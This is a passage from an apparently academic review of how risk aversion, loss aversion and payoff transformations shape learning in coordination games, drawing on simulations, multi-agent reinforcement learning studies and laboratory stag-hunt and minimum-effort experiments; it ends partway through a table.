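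Xie reads the gap between the money path and the square-root path as the effect of risk aversion. I would attribute only part of it to curvature. With $\lambda$ held at 1, the square root shrinks the difference between 9 and 4 from 5 to 1, so the player would learn slowly even without any dislike of risk. The lower share of pairs on Risky is better evidence of curvature's effect, because the pull of a missed 9 is 0.91 times the push of a matched Safe with money and 0.27 times with the square root, and rescaling the payoffs does not change those ratios.

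### Payoff assessment: the first round decides

Learners who keep a moving average of each action's payoffs and always pick the action with the higher average behave quite differently. *An Adaptive Learning Model in Coordination Games* studies their long-run behavior. Each action's average starts between the worst and best payoffs the action can give, and the weight on the newest payoff varies at random from round to round.

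In the running example the starting attraction of Safe must be 4, because Safe always pays 4. If both players start with an attraction to Risky above 4, they both play it, earn 9 and never switch. If Bob's attraction to Risky starts below 4, he plays Safe, earns 4 and never learns anything about Risky. Suppose Ann's starts at 6. With a constant weight of 0.1 on the newest payoff, it takes five failures to bring her below 4, after which she plays Safe for good. The first round therefore determines the outcome, and later rounds determine only how long it takes the more optimistic player to switch to Safe.

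A payoff curve can affect play here only through the starting attractions. Suppose each player initially guesses that the other will play Risky with probability 0.4 and averages the transformed payoffs. Risky's starting attraction is then 8.25 with squared payoffs, 4.2 with money payoffs and 3.6 with square-root payoffs. Pairs using squared or money payoffs coordinate on Risky immediately, while the pair using square roots never tries it.

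The paper proves that players in a coordination game end up at a strict equilibrium (one where any player who switched alone would earn less) with probability one if, at every other combination of choices, some player earns less than the maximin payoff. The running example meets this condition, since a lone Risky player earns 1 and could have earned 4. So do stag hunts, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The condition depends only on the order of the payoffs, which an increasing curve preserves. Risk attitude therefore cannot change whether these players coordinate, although it can change which equilibrium they reach and how long they take.

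The theorem does not cover every coordination game. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by staying on course while the other swerves. Two payoff assessors can both end up swerving forever. Either driver would gain by staying on course, but neither tries it again.

Players can also fail to match forever if their weights are constant instead of random. Suppose a game has two actions, Left and Right, and pays 2 if the players match and 0 if they don't, and both players put a weight of one half on the newest payoff. Ann starts with attractions of 1 for Left and 0.9 for Right, and Bob with 0.6 for Left and 1 for Right. Ann plays Left, Bob plays Right, and their attractions for the actions they played drop to 0.5. Now Ann prefers Right and Bob prefers Left, so they fail to match again, and this repeats forever. If both square their payoffs and starting attractions,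 Bob's attraction for Left is only 0.36. After the first round he stays with Right while Ann moves to it, and they match from then on. The convex curve helps here only because it stops the players from switching at the same time, and with other starting values it could make them do so.

### Artificial learners

Computer scientists have tested the same idea on learning programs, mostly because they want the programs to cooperate. Noorani's *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment first published with John Baras in *Risk-attitudes, Trust, and Emergence of Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022). Two small neural networks play a stag hunt in which Stag pays 5 if both choose it and 0 otherwise, while Hare pays 4 against Stag and 2 against Hare. Stag is the better choice only if the partner plays it more than two thirds of the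 time. Each network adjusts its choice probabilities to raise the average of $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is its total payoff over a 100-round episode.

Risk-neutral programs reached Hare by about the 2,500th episode. Risk-averse programs also reached Hare, and up to a point, more risk-averse programs got there faster. Two strongly risk-seeking programs ($\beta=1$) moved quickly to Stag. Two mildly risk-seeking programs ($\beta=0.25$) failed to coordinate, and one ended up playing Stag half the time while the other never played it.

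The size of each update in this method is proportional to $\beta e^{\beta R}$, so the risk parameter changes the speed of learning as well as the attitude to risk. This scaling problem again makes differences in speed hard to interpret. Differences in the final outcome are more informative, though Noorani notes that the value of $\beta$ needed for Stag depends on the payoffs, the starting probabilities and the other program's attitude to risk.

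Two 2026 studies report similar results in other stag hunts. In *The Price of Paranoia* (2026), a risk-seeking program kept cooperating, a risk-averse one switched to Hare, and a standard one played Stag about 63% of the time. The opponent drew its choice probabilities at random and did not learn, so the experiment is more about one learner in a noisy environment than about two learners learning to coordinate.

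*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trains two learners in a Stag Hunt where Stag pays 4 or 0, depending on the partner's choice, and Hare always pays 2. Against a partner who picks each action half the time, Stag and Hare have the same expected payoff, so even slight risk aversion favors Hare. The less risk-averse pairs earned a joint return of about 60, compared with about 20 for the most risk-averse. When the experimenters made the partner unreliable, the less risk-averse learners lost much of their return, while the return of the more risk-averse learners, who were playing Hare, barely changed.

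Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why risk-seeking works like optimism. For positive $\beta$, the entropic risk measure equals the highest average payoff the learner can reach by imagining different probabilities, after subtracting a penalty that grows as those probabilities move away from the real ones. In the running example, when Bob flips a coin and $\beta=0.2$, Ann values Risky as if he played it 83% of the time. That gives an average payoff of 7.66, and subtracting a penalty of 1.20 leaves 6.45. If both players act on such optimistic valuations, they can end up playing Risky together and receiving the high payoffs they imagined.

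In their first test, two programs moved around a small grid where the best joint position carried a penalty of 10 if one of them strayed. Risk-neutral programs mostly settled on a safer, worse position, while optimistic ones mostly settled on the best. The second test, in which two programs keep a ball centered on a table, gives much weaker evidence that optimism helps. Over ten runs, the best optimistic version averaged 169.2, compared with 167.1 for the plain version, which had a standard deviation of 4.1. In both tests the programs shared the same rewards, so no program's optimism could work against another's interests. Mohammadi and colleagues present their long-run theorems as a formal account of findings like these.

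### Loss aversion and prospect theory

Other studies change something besides the curvature of payoffs. *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) uses "loss aversion" to mean a dislike of earning less than one's partner. Its game has a high and a low reward, and both players get nothing if they go for the same one. A learner subtracts from its reward a share of how much more its partner earned over the last two rounds.

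The study ran 100 pairs for 10,000 rounds and measured fairness, the number of high rewards won by the less successful player divided by the number won by the other. Fairness rose to 1 sooner when the learners subtracted half of their shortfall relative to their partner than when they subtracted nothing. Disliking the shortfall gives the losing player a reason to contest the high reward, and the pair learns to take turns. This result is little evidence about concave curves, because a player that applies a curve only to its own money, whatever the curve's shape, would not care what the partner earned.

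*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates learners that maximize average payoff and learners with prospect-theory preferences, which measure payoffs from a reference point, weight losses 2.25 times as much as gains and distort probabilities. In its stag hunt, Stag pays 3 or 0 and Hare pays 2 or 1, depending on the other player's choice. Over 50,000 rounds, two average-payoff learners settled on Hare. Two prospect-theory learners settled on Stag when the reference point followed past payoffs, either their own or the opponent's. They mixed the two about evenly when it followed each learner's own estimates of what the game was worth.

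Prospect theory is probably not why the loss-averse learners reach the riskier outcome. By the paper's own count, the preferences changed the learner's choice in at most about 0.4% of rounds in the stag hunt. The two types of learner also differ in how they learn. The prospect-theory learner keeps a separate value for each combination of its own and its opponent's actions and forms beliefs about the opponent, while the average-payoff learner keeps only one value for each of its own actions. The simulations therefore largely compare belief learning with reinforcement.

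### From simulated learners to people

Waldner and colleagues say they are not offering a predictive model of human behavior, and simulated learners are so much slower than people that this alone would justify the caution. Noorani's risk-neutral programs needed some 250,000 rounds to settle on Hare. In Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's game, learners without the dislike of falling behind needed more than 100,000 rounds before they could always learn to take turns, while people do so in about 25. People also took turns more often when they could change direction mid-course, whereas the simulated learners in that version kept putting off the decision until the experimenters set a time limit.

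The modeler also sets the starting point, which people choose for themselves. Xie chose a low initial probability of 37% because it brings out the differences between learners, and notes that pairs who begin on Risky stay there for a wide range of parameters and utilities. A simulation can show that a concave curve would keep more pairs on Safe from such a start, but not how many people start there.

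Simulations also cannot show which cause lay behind an outcome, because different causes can produce the same play. Suppose that Ann uses payoff assessment and plays Safe in every round. She may have a square-root curve and have initially guessed that Bob would play Risky 40% of the time, which makes Risky worth 3.6 to her. Or she may value money at face value and have guessed 30%, which makes it worth 3.4. Raising the payoff for matching on Risky from 9 to 12 before play begins would distinguish the two cases, if her guess about Bob stayed the same. Risky would then be worth 4.3 to her if she valued money at face value, and she would try it. If she had the square-root curve, it would be worth 3.97, and she would not try it.

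## Laboratory coordination games: how subjects learn when the better outcome is riskier

Economists have watched people play coordination games in the laboratory since about 1990. The subjects usually know the payoff table, are not allowed to talk to each other, and play the same game for several rounds for real money. After each round they learn something about what the others did.

Experimenters often re-pair subjects after every round to discourage them from playing Risky at a loss for a few rounds to win a partner over. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pools data from eight stag-hunt experiments with changing partners and 970 subjects. In three of the eight, nobody met the same partner twice. Three others re-paired subjects at random. When eight people play 75 rounds that way, each meets every other about eleven times. Among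 games with a threshold of 0.8, subjects chose the risky action more often when they could expect to meet the same people more often.

In a two-player game, subjects who learn their partner's choice can work out the forgone payoff from the payoff table, so they have all the information a belief learner needs. In larger groups, experimenters often announce only a summary, such as the lowest choice anyone made. The eight experiments lasted between 8 and 75 rounds. Some experimenters pay subjects for one random round, and some pay in lottery tickets instead of money.

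### Groups that sink to the lowest effort

The best-known result comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 subjects each chose an effort from 1 to 7. If a subject chose $x$ and the lowest effort in the group was $N$, the subject earned

$$0.60+0.20N-0.10x$$

dollars. An effort of 1 earned a sure 70 cents. An effort of 7 earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7, and 10 cents if even one person chose 1. Every effort is a strict equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, and higher ones pay everybody more.

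In the first round, 31% of the subjects chose an effort of 7 and only 2% chose 1, but over about ten rounds efforts fell towards 1, the worst equilibrium. The subjects then played the same game in random pairs, with a new partner each round and the lower of the two efforts setting the payoff. In these pairs, efforts moved slowly and showed little or no trend.

A payoff curve has little effect in a large group, so the large-group result is weak evidence of risk aversion. Suppose that a subject considers only efforts 7 and 1, and thinks that each of 14 others will independently choose 7 with probability $p$. If payoffs are valued in plain money, 7 is the better choice when $p^{14}$ exceeds one half, which requires $p$ above 0.95. Squaring the payoffs lowers this threshold to 0.91, and taking their square roots raises it to 0.97. Almost no realistic belief supports 7 under any of the three curves.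 In a pair, the thresholds are 0.29 for squares, 0.50 for money and 0.63 for square roots, so attitude to risk can matter much more there.

Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, explains why groups that began in much the same way ended in different places. His comparison includes a second set of experiments by the same three economists, in which nine subjects played together and the median effort determined their payoffs. In his model, subject $i$ chooses effort

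$$x_{i,t}=\beta\,y_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,x_{i,t-1}+\zeta_{i,t},$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is the minimum or median announced after the last round and $\zeta_{i,t}$ is a random shock. The shock represents the subject's private guess about how others will respond. Its variance shrinks as subjects learn to predict each other.

Without shocks, every subject would move part of the way towards the announced minimum and nobody would go below it, so it would never change. In the large groups, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases where it still could. Shocks account for these falls. When somebody guesses a little low and lands below the current minimum, the announced minimum drops and the others move towards it. Crawford compares this to a faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone has arrived. People come a little later each time to avoid waiting for the others, until they learn to predict each other's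 arrival and all come equally late.

The average effort at which a group ends up is approximately

$$\alpha_0+\mu\beta S.$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the average effort in the first round, and $S$ is the spread of the subjects' efforts added up over all rounds. $\mu$ is the expected value of the minimum or median when each subject's effort is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and it is −1.74 for the minimum of 15 draws. Crawford estimates $\alpha_0=5.45$ and $\beta=0.25$ for the large groups and puts $S$ at 10 or more, so the formula gives a final effort of at most 1.1. For a median, $\mu$ is zero, so a group stays near its starting point. The random pairs also behave like a median game, because a subject who might meet anyone does best by matching the middle of the population.

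In all twelve of the median groups, play settled on the median of the first round. Crawford's estimates suggest that the first round matters somewhat less than this result implies, since in his model the first median explains between 46% and 81% of the variance in the final one, depending on the payoffs.

In Crawford's model, errors die out too soon to erase the effects of the early rounds, so the group stays where those rounds led it. The theorems about rare mistakes assume that errors continue forever, so the starting point eventually stops mattering.

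Crawford's estimates take the first-round efforts as given, but risk attitudes could affect those efforts. A subject who raises her effort by one step gains 10 cents if everyone else chooses at least the new level and loses 10 cents otherwise. The loss comes when the group's effort is low and her payoff is already lower, so under a concave curve it counts for more than an equal gain. She therefore chooses a lower effort than a risk-neutral subject with the same beliefs.

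### Three stag hunts with the same threshold

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) asked whether the outcome depends on how much players lose by choosing wrongly. They compared three stag hunts, called 2R, R and 0.6R. In each, Stag paid 45 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise, and only the payoffs to Hare varied. If $p$ is the probability that the opponent plays Stag, the expected advantage of Stag over Hare is $50(p-0.8)$ in 2R, $25(p-0.8)$ in R and $15(p-0.8)$ in 0.6R. Stag is therefore the better choice in all three games when $p$ is above 0.8. The multiplier, which they called the optimization premium, determines how much a player loses by choosing wrongly at a given $p$.

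Each game had eight sessions of eight subjects, who played 75 rounds with random re-pairing. The table shows the share of subjects who chose Stag in the first and eighth rounds, using data from Dal Bó and colleagues. Their figures for 0.6R also include eight sessions from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

| Game | Hare against Stag | Hare against Hare | Premium | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 8 | Lowest and highest session, round 8 |
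|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2R | 35 | 40 | 50 | 53% | 31% | 0% and 75% |
| R | 40 | 20 | 25 | 70% | 55% | 13% and 88% |
| 0.6R | 42 | 12 | 15 | 75% | 71% | 38% and 100% |

With a threshold of 0.8, Stag at first earned less on average than the safer choice in all three games, and subjects abandoned it fastest where the difference was largest. A subject who thinks that 60% of the others play Stag gives up only 3 units by playing it too in 0.6R, compared with 10 in 2R. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck concluded that subjects responded more to their experience, and converged faster, when the premium was larger. When the premium was small, subjects left Stag slowly enough that it could recover, and by the eighth round everyone played Stag in at least one of the sixteen sessions in the 0.6R row.

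The three games share a threshold only if subjects weigh payoffs at face value. If subjects transform payoffs, both the threshold and the premium shift by different amounts in each game, so these results may not be clean evidence that incentives affect the speed and direction of learning.

| Payoffs weighed as | Threshold in 2R | Threshold in R | Threshold in 0.6R | Premium in 2R, R and 0.6R, relative to R |
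|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.5, 1, 0.8 |
| Money | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2, 1, 0.6 |
| Power 1.25 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 2.3, 1, 0.55 |
| Square | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.9, 1, 0.5 |

Suppose subjects were mildly risk loving, with an exponent of 1.25, and chose the better action given what the others had been doing. The first-round share choosing stag was below the game's threshold in 2R (53%) and R (70%) and above it in 0.6R (75%). Without any role for the premium, stag should then lose ground in 2R and R but not in 0.6R, which is roughly what happened.

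Under the same assumption, a square-root curve gives the wrong order, since the threshold is highest in 0.6R. It gives the right order if choices are noisy, as in logit choice, because the size of the advantage then matters. For a subject who expects 60% of the others to play Stag, Hare's advantage in the expected square root of the payoff is 2.1 in 2R, 1.6 in R and 1.2 in 0.6R. So if the choice rule is flexible enough, a concave curve, a convex curve or no curve can fit the data.

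The games also differ in how safe Hare is. Its payoff is 35 or 40 in 2R but 42 or 12 in 0.6R. In *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental stag-hunt games* (2012), Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen, who ran the later sessions in the table, set out to separate this difference from the premium. They divide the range of Hare's payoffs by the range of Stag's and call the result the riskiness ratio. It is 0.11 in 2R, 0.44 in R and 0.67 in 0.6R, so it falls as the premium rises.

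In the three games, subjects chose Stag less often when the ratio was lowered at a constant premium, but raising the premium at a constant ratio did not change how often they chose it. A larger premium did make subjects respond more to the history of play. The premium therefore seems to affect how closely people follow their experience, while the spread of the payoffs affects which action they choose. This makes attitude to risk a possible explanation again, though it does not show the shape of the payoff weighting curve.

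### First choices and later ones

In the pooled data, much of the threshold's effect comes from experience. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated how the probability of choosing Stag depends on the threshold, allowing separately for whether Stag is risk-dominant. Lowering the threshold by ten percentage points raised the probability of Stag by about 3 points in the first round, too little to distinguish from zero. By the eighth round the effect was 18 points. Subjects don't seem to start with a clear sense of the threshold, and they learn about it by playing.

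Dal Bó and colleagues then ran a new experiment in which subjects played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. The pattern was similar, but sessions of the same game could end with very different shares of Stag choices. In one game, where the threshold was 0.43 and Stag was risk-dominant, the share rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

Subjects' choices also depended on whether they played a game alone or alongside others. In one game, Stag paid 90 or 20 and Hare paid 65 or 60, for a threshold of 0.62. Among subjects who played all 16 games, the share choosing Stag in this game had fallen to 20% by the last round. Subjects who played only this game chose Stag much more often, and the share rose with experience. Because the payoffs were the same, no payoff curve applied to one game at a time can explain the gap. A curve estimated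 from one experimental format may not carry over to another.

### Was the bad start an accident?

A group that starts badly may continue badly because early play locks it in, in which case the same people might have done well with a luckier start. Or its members may be cautious people, both in the first round and afterwards. Al-Ubaydli (2011), in *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

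Seven players chose between a safe action and a risky one that paid off only if the median player chose it too. After two rounds, the computer removed one player at random and split the rest into two groups of three for a third and final round. In the human sessions, six of these small groups came from a good start and six from a bad one. All twelve repeated the outcome they had seen, the same complete lock-in found in the earlier median experiments.

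In the other sessions, four of the seven players were computers that all made the same randomly picked choice in both rounds, and everyone knew this. The computers determined the median, so the experimenter could assign good and bad starts at random. The three humans then played the last round alone. All nine groups with a good start kept the good outcome, but only three of the ten with a bad start stayed with the bad one. The effect of the starting point fell from 100 percentage points to 30, and the remaining effect is only marginally significant with so few groups (p = 0.08).

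Al-Ubaydli takes the gap as evidence that groups with a bad start differed from the others before play began. He also measured the subjects' attitudes to risk after the game by giving them 20 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. He used the choices to estimate an exponent for each subject's power curve. In the human sessions, the average exponent was 0.52 for those who began with the safe action and 0.67 for those who began with the risky one. In the computer sessions, the averages were 0.59 and 0.71. Both differences are significant at the 5% level and are between half and two thirds of a standard deviation. Someone with an exponent of 0.52 would value an even chance of $30 or nothing at $7.90, and someone with 0.67 would value it at $10.70.

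The experiment gives some support to the idea that attitude to risk affects where groups end up, but the human and computer sessions also differed in what players could learn from a bad start. In the human sessions, a bad start showed each player that at least four of the seven had chosen the safe action, while in the computer sessions it showed only the result of a random draw. A belief learner would give the computers' choices less weight even if everybody had the same attitude to risk, so part of the fall from 100 to 30 may not be due to caution.

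The gap between the exponents would also change very few subjects' choices unless many of them held beliefs close to one half. In the running example, raising the exponent from 0.52 to 0.67 lowers the threshold for Risky only from 0.49 to 0.46. The measured exponent may be a proxy for something broader, such as optimism about other people.

### Risk attitudes measured outside the game

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, had subjects choose between a sure payment and a risky option in both lotteries and coordination games. In the lotteries the risky option paid with a known probability, and in the coordination games it paid only if enough other people also chose it. Because both settings use the same format, we can compare the sure amounts at which a subject switches between options.

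In the running example, we can separate Ann's payoff curve from her belief about Bob by comparing how she values a lottery with how she values the game. Suppose she values a lottery with even odds of 9 or 1 at 4, which fits a square-root curve, and values playing Risky against Bob at 5. If she has the same curve in the game, she must think Bob will play Risky with probability 0.62. An observer who assumed she valued money at face value would put her belief at 0.50.

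In a 2004 working paper, Heinemann and colleagues report that play in three coordination games was related to risk aversion, age and a taste for new experiences. Büyükboyacı and Küçükşenel (2017), in *Coordination with indirect messages in the stag-hunt game*, summarize the published result as showing that players who avoid risk also avoid uncertainty about other people. Girtz, Hill and Owens (2017) found that risk-averse subjects made risky choices less often than risk-loving ones over a series of games. These attitudes seemed to have a stronger effect when subjects were responsible for another player's earnings in a stag hunt.

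Other studies found less evidence that risk attitudes affect play. Kos (2012), in *Behavioral Determinants of Play in a Stag-Hunt Coordination Game*, tried several common measures of risk attitude in a pilot study, and none explained first-round choices in a repeated stag hunt. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2010), in *Patience, cognitive skill and coordination in the repeated stag hunt*, measured risk aversion, patience and cognitive ability. Cognitive ability made no difference, but pairs who were more patient on average coordinated on Stag more often over ten rounds. Patience is a plausible cause when the same partners stay together, because a player who keeps choosing Stag alone gives up payoff now to teach the other player to choose it too. Someone who estimated a payoff curve from that player's choices would conclude that the player was risk loving.

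Dal Bó and colleagues tried to remove the effect of risk attitudes rather than measure them. Half of the 140 subjects in their main experiment earned dollars in proportion to their points. For the other half, the points were the percentage chance of winning $35. An expected-utility maximizer who can win only $35 or nothing should maximize the chance of winning, whatever the shape of the utility curve, so this method should make everybody act as if risk neutral.

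Paying in lottery tickets made almost no difference. The two groups differed significantly in 3 of the 16 games in the first round and in none by the last. In the pooled data, where three of the eight experiments used them, the estimated effect on the share choosing Stag was −2 percentage points in the first round and +4 in the eighth. The eighth-round estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 9 points.

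Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk attitudes do not affect behavior in these games. That conclusion is fair for expected-utility maximizers, but it may not hold for learners. Both groups saw the same points on the screen, so if subjects apply a curve to the points themselves as they store or compare them, both groups would apply the same curve and play alike, as they did. The lottery method removes the curvature of utility for money but may leave the curvature in the learning rule.

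Even if people have stable attitudes to lotteries, these may not carry over to uncertainty about a partner. Bolton, Feldhaus and Ockenfels (2016), in *Social Interaction Promotes Risk Taking in a Stag Hunt Game*, found that people take more risk in a stag hunt when the uncertainty comes from another person. The players' aligned interests may make them more trusting. Buyukboyaci (2014), in *Risk attitudes and the stag-hunt game*, found that subjects' readiness to take the risky action depended on what they were told about their opponent's attitude to risk. A subject who knows that the other player is cautious has a reason to play safe, whatever her own attitude to risk.

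Nearly all the positive evidence here concerns first choices. Heinemann and colleagues used one-shot games, and Kos looked only at the first round. Al-Ubaydli reports one comparison after experience, among the 30 subjects whom the computers had led to the bad outcome. Those who then tried the risky action had an average exponent 0.14 higher than those who did not (p = 0.10). The experiments that follow learning over many rounds, such as those of van Huyck and colleagues and of Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, did not relate each subject's play to a separate measure of their risk attitude. There is reasonable evidence that cautious people start more cautiously, but very little about whether they learn differently afterwards.

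### When the payoffs themselves are lotteries

In the games discussed so far, a subject's payoff is certain once everyone has chosen. In *Learning in games with risky payoffs*, Shafran (2012) replaced fixed payoffs with lotteries in coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas to find out whether subjects learn from the amount they drew or from the lottery's average payoff.

Suppose each payoff in the running example is now a chance of winning 10. Two players who match on Risky each have a 90% chance, a lone Risky player has a 10% chance, and Safe always gives a 40% chance. The average payoffs are still 9, 1 and 4. Ann uses payoff assessment with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and starts with attractions of 5 for Risky and 4 for Safe. If she learns from averages, a match on Risky raises its attraction to 7. If she learns from draws, then after one match in ten she wins nothing, the attraction of Risky drops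 to 2.5, and she switches to Safe even though the pair had coordinated. With independent draws, at least one of the two players wins nothing in 19% of the rounds when both play Risky.

Shafran fitted a general model that includes reinforcement, belief learning and EWA as special cases. In every experiment, some subjects learned from past draws. How much the draws counted relative to the expected payoffs depended on the game, so a single weight would not describe both kinds of game. The draws counted for less when the probabilities shown to subjects equalled the expected payoffs, perhaps because subjects could then read those payoffs straight off the table. They counted for more when subjects also learned what their unchosen actions would have earned.

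Denrell found that information about forgone payoffs increases risk taking, and Shafran's result suggests that it also draws subjects' attention to the luck of each round and away from average payoffs.

For a learner who stores draws, a payoff curve in such a game can change the speed of learning but not the preference between the actions. The only possible payoffs are 10 and 0, and any increasing curve gives them the same two values after rescaling. If subjects in a game like this avoid Risky, the more likely causes are the weight they give to recent draws and their beliefs about the other players.

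### Avoiding losses

A third group of experiments by van Huyck and coauthors suggests a different reason groups might reach the better outcome. They returned to the nine-player median game, but had 18 subjects bid each round for the nine places. If everybody chose effort $e$, each earned $0.60+0.10e$ dollars, from 70 cents for the lowest effort to $1.30 for the highest. Without the auction, all six groups had settled on an inefficient effort. With it, all eight groups bid the price up to a level that only earnings in the best equilibrium could cover, and then reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds.

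Crawford attributes the improvement to two causes, neither of which requires a payoff curve. He attributes about half to the most optimistic subjects winning the places and the upward drift this creates, and the other half to forward induction, the reasoning that anyone who has paid $1.25 for a place must be planning to choose 7.

Cachon and Camerer (1996) proposed another explanation, loss avoidance, in which people expect others to avoid any choice that is certain to lose money. They charged subjects a fee to play a median game. Coordination improved when the fee was optional, as forward induction predicts. It also improved when everybody had to pay, although a compulsory fee does not reveal players' plans or screen out pessimists. The fee also leaves incentives unchanged because it lowers every payoff by the same amount.

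Loss avoidance and loss aversion can have opposite effects on coordination. Suppose that Ann and Bob must each pay 5 to play. Safe now loses 1 for certain, while Risky gains 4 if both play it and loses 4 otherwise. If Ann believes that Bob will refuse a certain loss, she expects him to play Risky and does so herself. If instead she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the probability of Bob playing Risky that she needs before she will play it rises from 0.375 to 0.5, because playing Risky alone now brings a large loss. Loss aversion therefore implies that the fee should have made coordination worse.

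A more flexible curve can reverse this. If Ann takes square roots of gains and of the size of losses, and still counts losses double, the fee lowers her threshold from 0.5 to 0.33, because the square root shrinks the difference between losing 1 and losing 4. Better coordination after a fee is therefore evidence against the simplest form of loss aversion, but not against every curve with a reference point.

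Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda (2012) tested the idea in three versions of a stag hunt whose payoffs differed only by a constant. They distinguished avoiding a certain loss, as with the fee of 5, from avoiding a possible one. With a fee of 2, for example, Safe would earn a sure 2 while a failed attempt at Risky would lose 1, so avoiding possible losses would favor Safe. Where play differed significantly between versions, it did so in the direction that the two kinds of loss avoidance predict. The differences were hard to detect in the first round and grew with experience. If loss avoidance were only a guess about what others will rule out, it should matter most at the start, when subjects have no other information. The growth of the effect suggests that subjects also treat the losses they actually suffer differently from gains.

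## Experiments that change the level, size or randomness of payoffs

*Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt* (2007) first reported the stag hunts in which Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda added constants to the payoffs. Adding a constant to all payoffs should not affect a risk-neutral player, and neither should multiplying them all by the same positive number or replacing each with a lottery of the same average. If people learn differently after such a change, that is evidence about how they process payoffs.

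Suppose a learner takes the square root of each payoff. Adding a constant moves all the payoffs to a flatter part of the curve, which shrinks the gap between a good payoff and a bad one and should slow learning. Multiplying the payoffs by 4 doubles every gap, which should speed up learning without changing how the player ranks gambles. A learner who judges payoffs against a reference point should react to a shift only until the reference point catches up. Scaling up payoffs should make a learner who weights them linearly and chooses by the logit formula choose less noisily. Xie's proposition implies that this learner should react to an added constant only if the learning rule treats chosen and unchosen actions differently. Making payoffs random should slow learning for anyone who learns from the amounts received, whether or not they weight those amounts linearly.

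### Adding a constant to every payoff

In *On Learning To Become a Successful Loser*, Bereby-Meyer and Erev (1998) asked 42 students to guess 500 times which of two colors would appear. One color came up 70% of the time, so the best policy was to guess it every time. People learn this slowly. In earlier experiments, they typically guessed the more common color about 70% of the time after 100 or 200 trials, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

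One group earned 4 points for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. A second gained 2 points for a right guess and lost 2 for a wrong one, and a third earned 0 for a right guess and lost 4 for a wrong one. The groups started with 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 points, respectively, so the same guesses led to the same final earnings in every group. The group that could not lose points guessed the common color significantly less often than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

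A right guess earned 4 points more than a wrong one in every group. Choice noise that depends only on payoff gaps therefore can't explain the result, and neither can a curve applied to total earnings. The stakes were small, because always guessing the common color earned only about $1.20 more, on average, than guessing at random.

Bereby-Meyer and Erev compared seven learning models, and only the reinforcement rule with an adjustable reference point reproduced the difference between the groups. With the reinforcement measured from the reference point, as $x-R(t)$, the full update is

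$$A_k(t+1)=\max\big[\nu,\;(1-\varphi)A_k(t)+E_k\big],$$

where $E_k$ is $(1-\varepsilon)(x-R(t))$ for the action played and $\varepsilon(x-R(t))$ for the other action. The parameter $\varphi=0.001$ makes old experience fade slowly, and $\varepsilon=0.2$ lets some of the reinforcement spill over to the action not played. The tiny floor $\nu$ keeps the attractions positive, as proportional choice requires.

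The reference point starts at zero, so in the group that earned 4 or 0, guessing the common color brings an average reinforcement of 2.8 and guessing the rare color brings 1.2. Both attractions grow, and the learner keeps guessing the rare color. With payoffs of 2 and −2, the averages are +0.8 and −0.8, so the rare color's attraction falls toward the floor. With payoffs of 0 and −4, both guesses bring punishment at first, with more for the rare color. The reference point also drifts downward, so a payoff of 0 soon counts as a gain.

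With parameters taken from earlier games, this model predicted the observed choice rates with a root-mean-square error of about 4 percentage points. The best of the other models had an error of 5 points, even after Bereby-Meyer and Erev had refitted it to the data. This difference is small, so the stronger evidence is that none of the other models reproduced the order of the groups.

### Where the effect stops

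Erev and colleagues first tested whether the effect carries over to games. In their experiment, 28 pairs of students played 500 rounds of a game in which one player's win was the other's loss. The students did not see the payoff table, and their choices determined only the probability of winning. In half the pairs, players earned 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the other half, they earned 0.5 and −0.5. Players chose the action that had paid better so far 63.2% of the time in the first condition and 67.9% in the second, a small but significant difference.

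However, the reference-point model implausibly predicts that a learner paid 104 for a right guess and 100 for a wrong one would still be guessing almost at random after 500 rounds. The reference point would need about 390 rounds to climb from zero to 100, and until then both guesses would bring large reinforcements of nearly equal size.

Erev and colleagues tested a milder version of this case with 28 new subjects. One group earned 6 or 2, and the other lost 2 or 6, again with starting balances that equalized total earnings. The two groups learned at about the same rate. They did about as well as the earlier group that earned 4 or 0, and significantly worse than the groups that lost points only for wrong guesses. The 8-point shift between the two new groups had no detectable effect, although a 2-point shift had changed learning considerably.

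One possible repair to the model is to start the reference point at zero when zero is a possible payoff, and at the worst payoff otherwise. To test this, Erev and colleagues added 50 trials that paid 0 whatever the subject guessed. The two groups still learned at the same rate, whether or not subjects were told that those trials were irrelevant. Each group had only nine subjects, so the tests could have missed a moderate effect.

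The table helps show whether a fixed payoff curve could explain all five conditions. It gives the gap in utility between a right and a wrong guess for three curves, each assigning zero utility to a payoff of 0. For a logit learner who tracks average utility, this gap determines how strongly the learner ends up favoring the common color.

| Payoffs for right and wrong guesses | Learning observed | Square root | Square root, losses count double | Exponent 0.88, losses count 2.25 times |
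|---|---|---|---|---|
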